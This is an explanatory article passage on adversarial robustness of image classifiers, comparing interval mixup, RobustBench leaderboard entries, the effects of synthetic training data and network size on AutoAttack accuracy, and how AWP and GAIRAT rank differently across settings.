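| | Yes | 62.67% | 54.10% | 58.47% | 57.90% |

On the two photograph datasets, interval mixup raises clean accuracy by about three points and accuracy under AutoAttack by about two. On rotated MNIST, it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points. Krukowski and colleagues also report that interval mixup considerably raises certified accuracy, the share of images for which the network's answer is both correct and guaranteed.

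On split CIFAR-100, accuracy is 46.5% under FGSM but 63.1% under AutoAttack, which is odd because AutoAttack should be far stronger. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the epsilons used in training and in the attack. But if all the attacks used the same epsilon, AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial examples that one step of FGSM found. The certified results don't have this weakness because they involve no attack.

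The 63% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 isn't comparable with the 28% that the strongest version of Robust Alignment reached on the whole dataset. It would be extraordinary for a standard classifier, but each task here contains only some of the hundred classes, and the network knows which task an image belongs to.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench covers more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download. The organisers run AutoAttack on every model, also accept results from adaptive attacks, and list its lowest demonstrated accuracy.

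*Initial Query*, a page on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 table, apparently from about 2024. Its two leading models had these results at an epsilon of 8:

- 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy
- 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy

The record in late 2026 may well be higher, since new models can only raise it, though a better attack could lower the old models' scores. Even at 71%, the leading model fails under attack on 22% of test images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

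Both models trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many images as in CIFAR-10's training set. The "70-16" in their names means they have roughly 70 layers, each 16 times the usual width. The number of weights grows roughly with depth and with the square of width, so a 70-16 network has about seven times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10 and needs about seven times as much computation for each forward-backward pass.

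### How much comes from data and how much from size?

No single experiment separates the two, but CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8 from *Robust Alignment* and the copied leaderboard give a rough idea.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | None | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD training | None | 87.49% | 50.96% |
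| PreActResNet-18, strongest RAAT version | None | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 10 million synthetic | 86.68% | 60.27% |
| 70-16 network | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |

Without extra images, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 adds 4.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.2 under AutoAttack. Training a small network on synthetic images helps more than making it larger. The PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million of them is 4.6 points more accurate on clean images and 7.0 points more robust than the strongest RAAT version. It also beats the PGD-trained wide network by 7.7 points under AutoAttack, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The training methods differ, so data may not explain the whole gap.

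Network size seems to matter more when data are plentiful. The leading 70-16 network is 12.4 points more robust than the PreActResNet-18, although it used half as many synthetic images. Some of that gap could come from more realistic images, longer training or a better training method. But the gap also fits the idea that a small network can't learn everything in so much data, and that a large one memorises its training set when it has only 50,000 photographs.

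Extra training images raise both clean accuracy and robustness, which supports Raghunathan and colleagues' view that a shortage of data causes much of the tradeoff between the two.

Some large-scale training still uses mixing. The sample code on RobustBench's front page loads a 70-16 network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix and extra data. But CutMix doesn't blend pixels, and PIAT and Robust Alignment leave out IAT's step of blending separately attacked images of different objects.

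### Comparing methods fairly

These differences make published scores easy to misread. When Wang and colleagues retrained IAT on a wide network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was almost 29 points below the leading model's, but the network was trained without extra images and had a small fraction of the leader's weights. PGD training under the same conditions scored only about four points higher than IAT, so mixing explains at most a few points of the gap.

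The ranking of two methods can depend on the setting. GAIRAT gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, while AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) makes the network robust to small changes in its weights. On the leaderboard, where both used extra data and WideResNet-28-10, they are almost tied. In *Robust Alignment*'s comparison, which used PreActResNet-18 and no extra data, AWP is far ahead.

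| Method | AutoAttack, WideResNet-28-10 with extra data | AutoAttack, PreActResNet-18 without extra data |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.04% | 50.09% |
| GAIRAT | 59.64% | 37.70% |

The GAIRAT entry on the leaderboard used an epsilon of about 7.9 instead of 8, a difference too small to matter here. The leaderboard shows a gap of 0.4 points between the two methods, but someone who picks GAIRAT for a small network with no extra data could lose 12 points.
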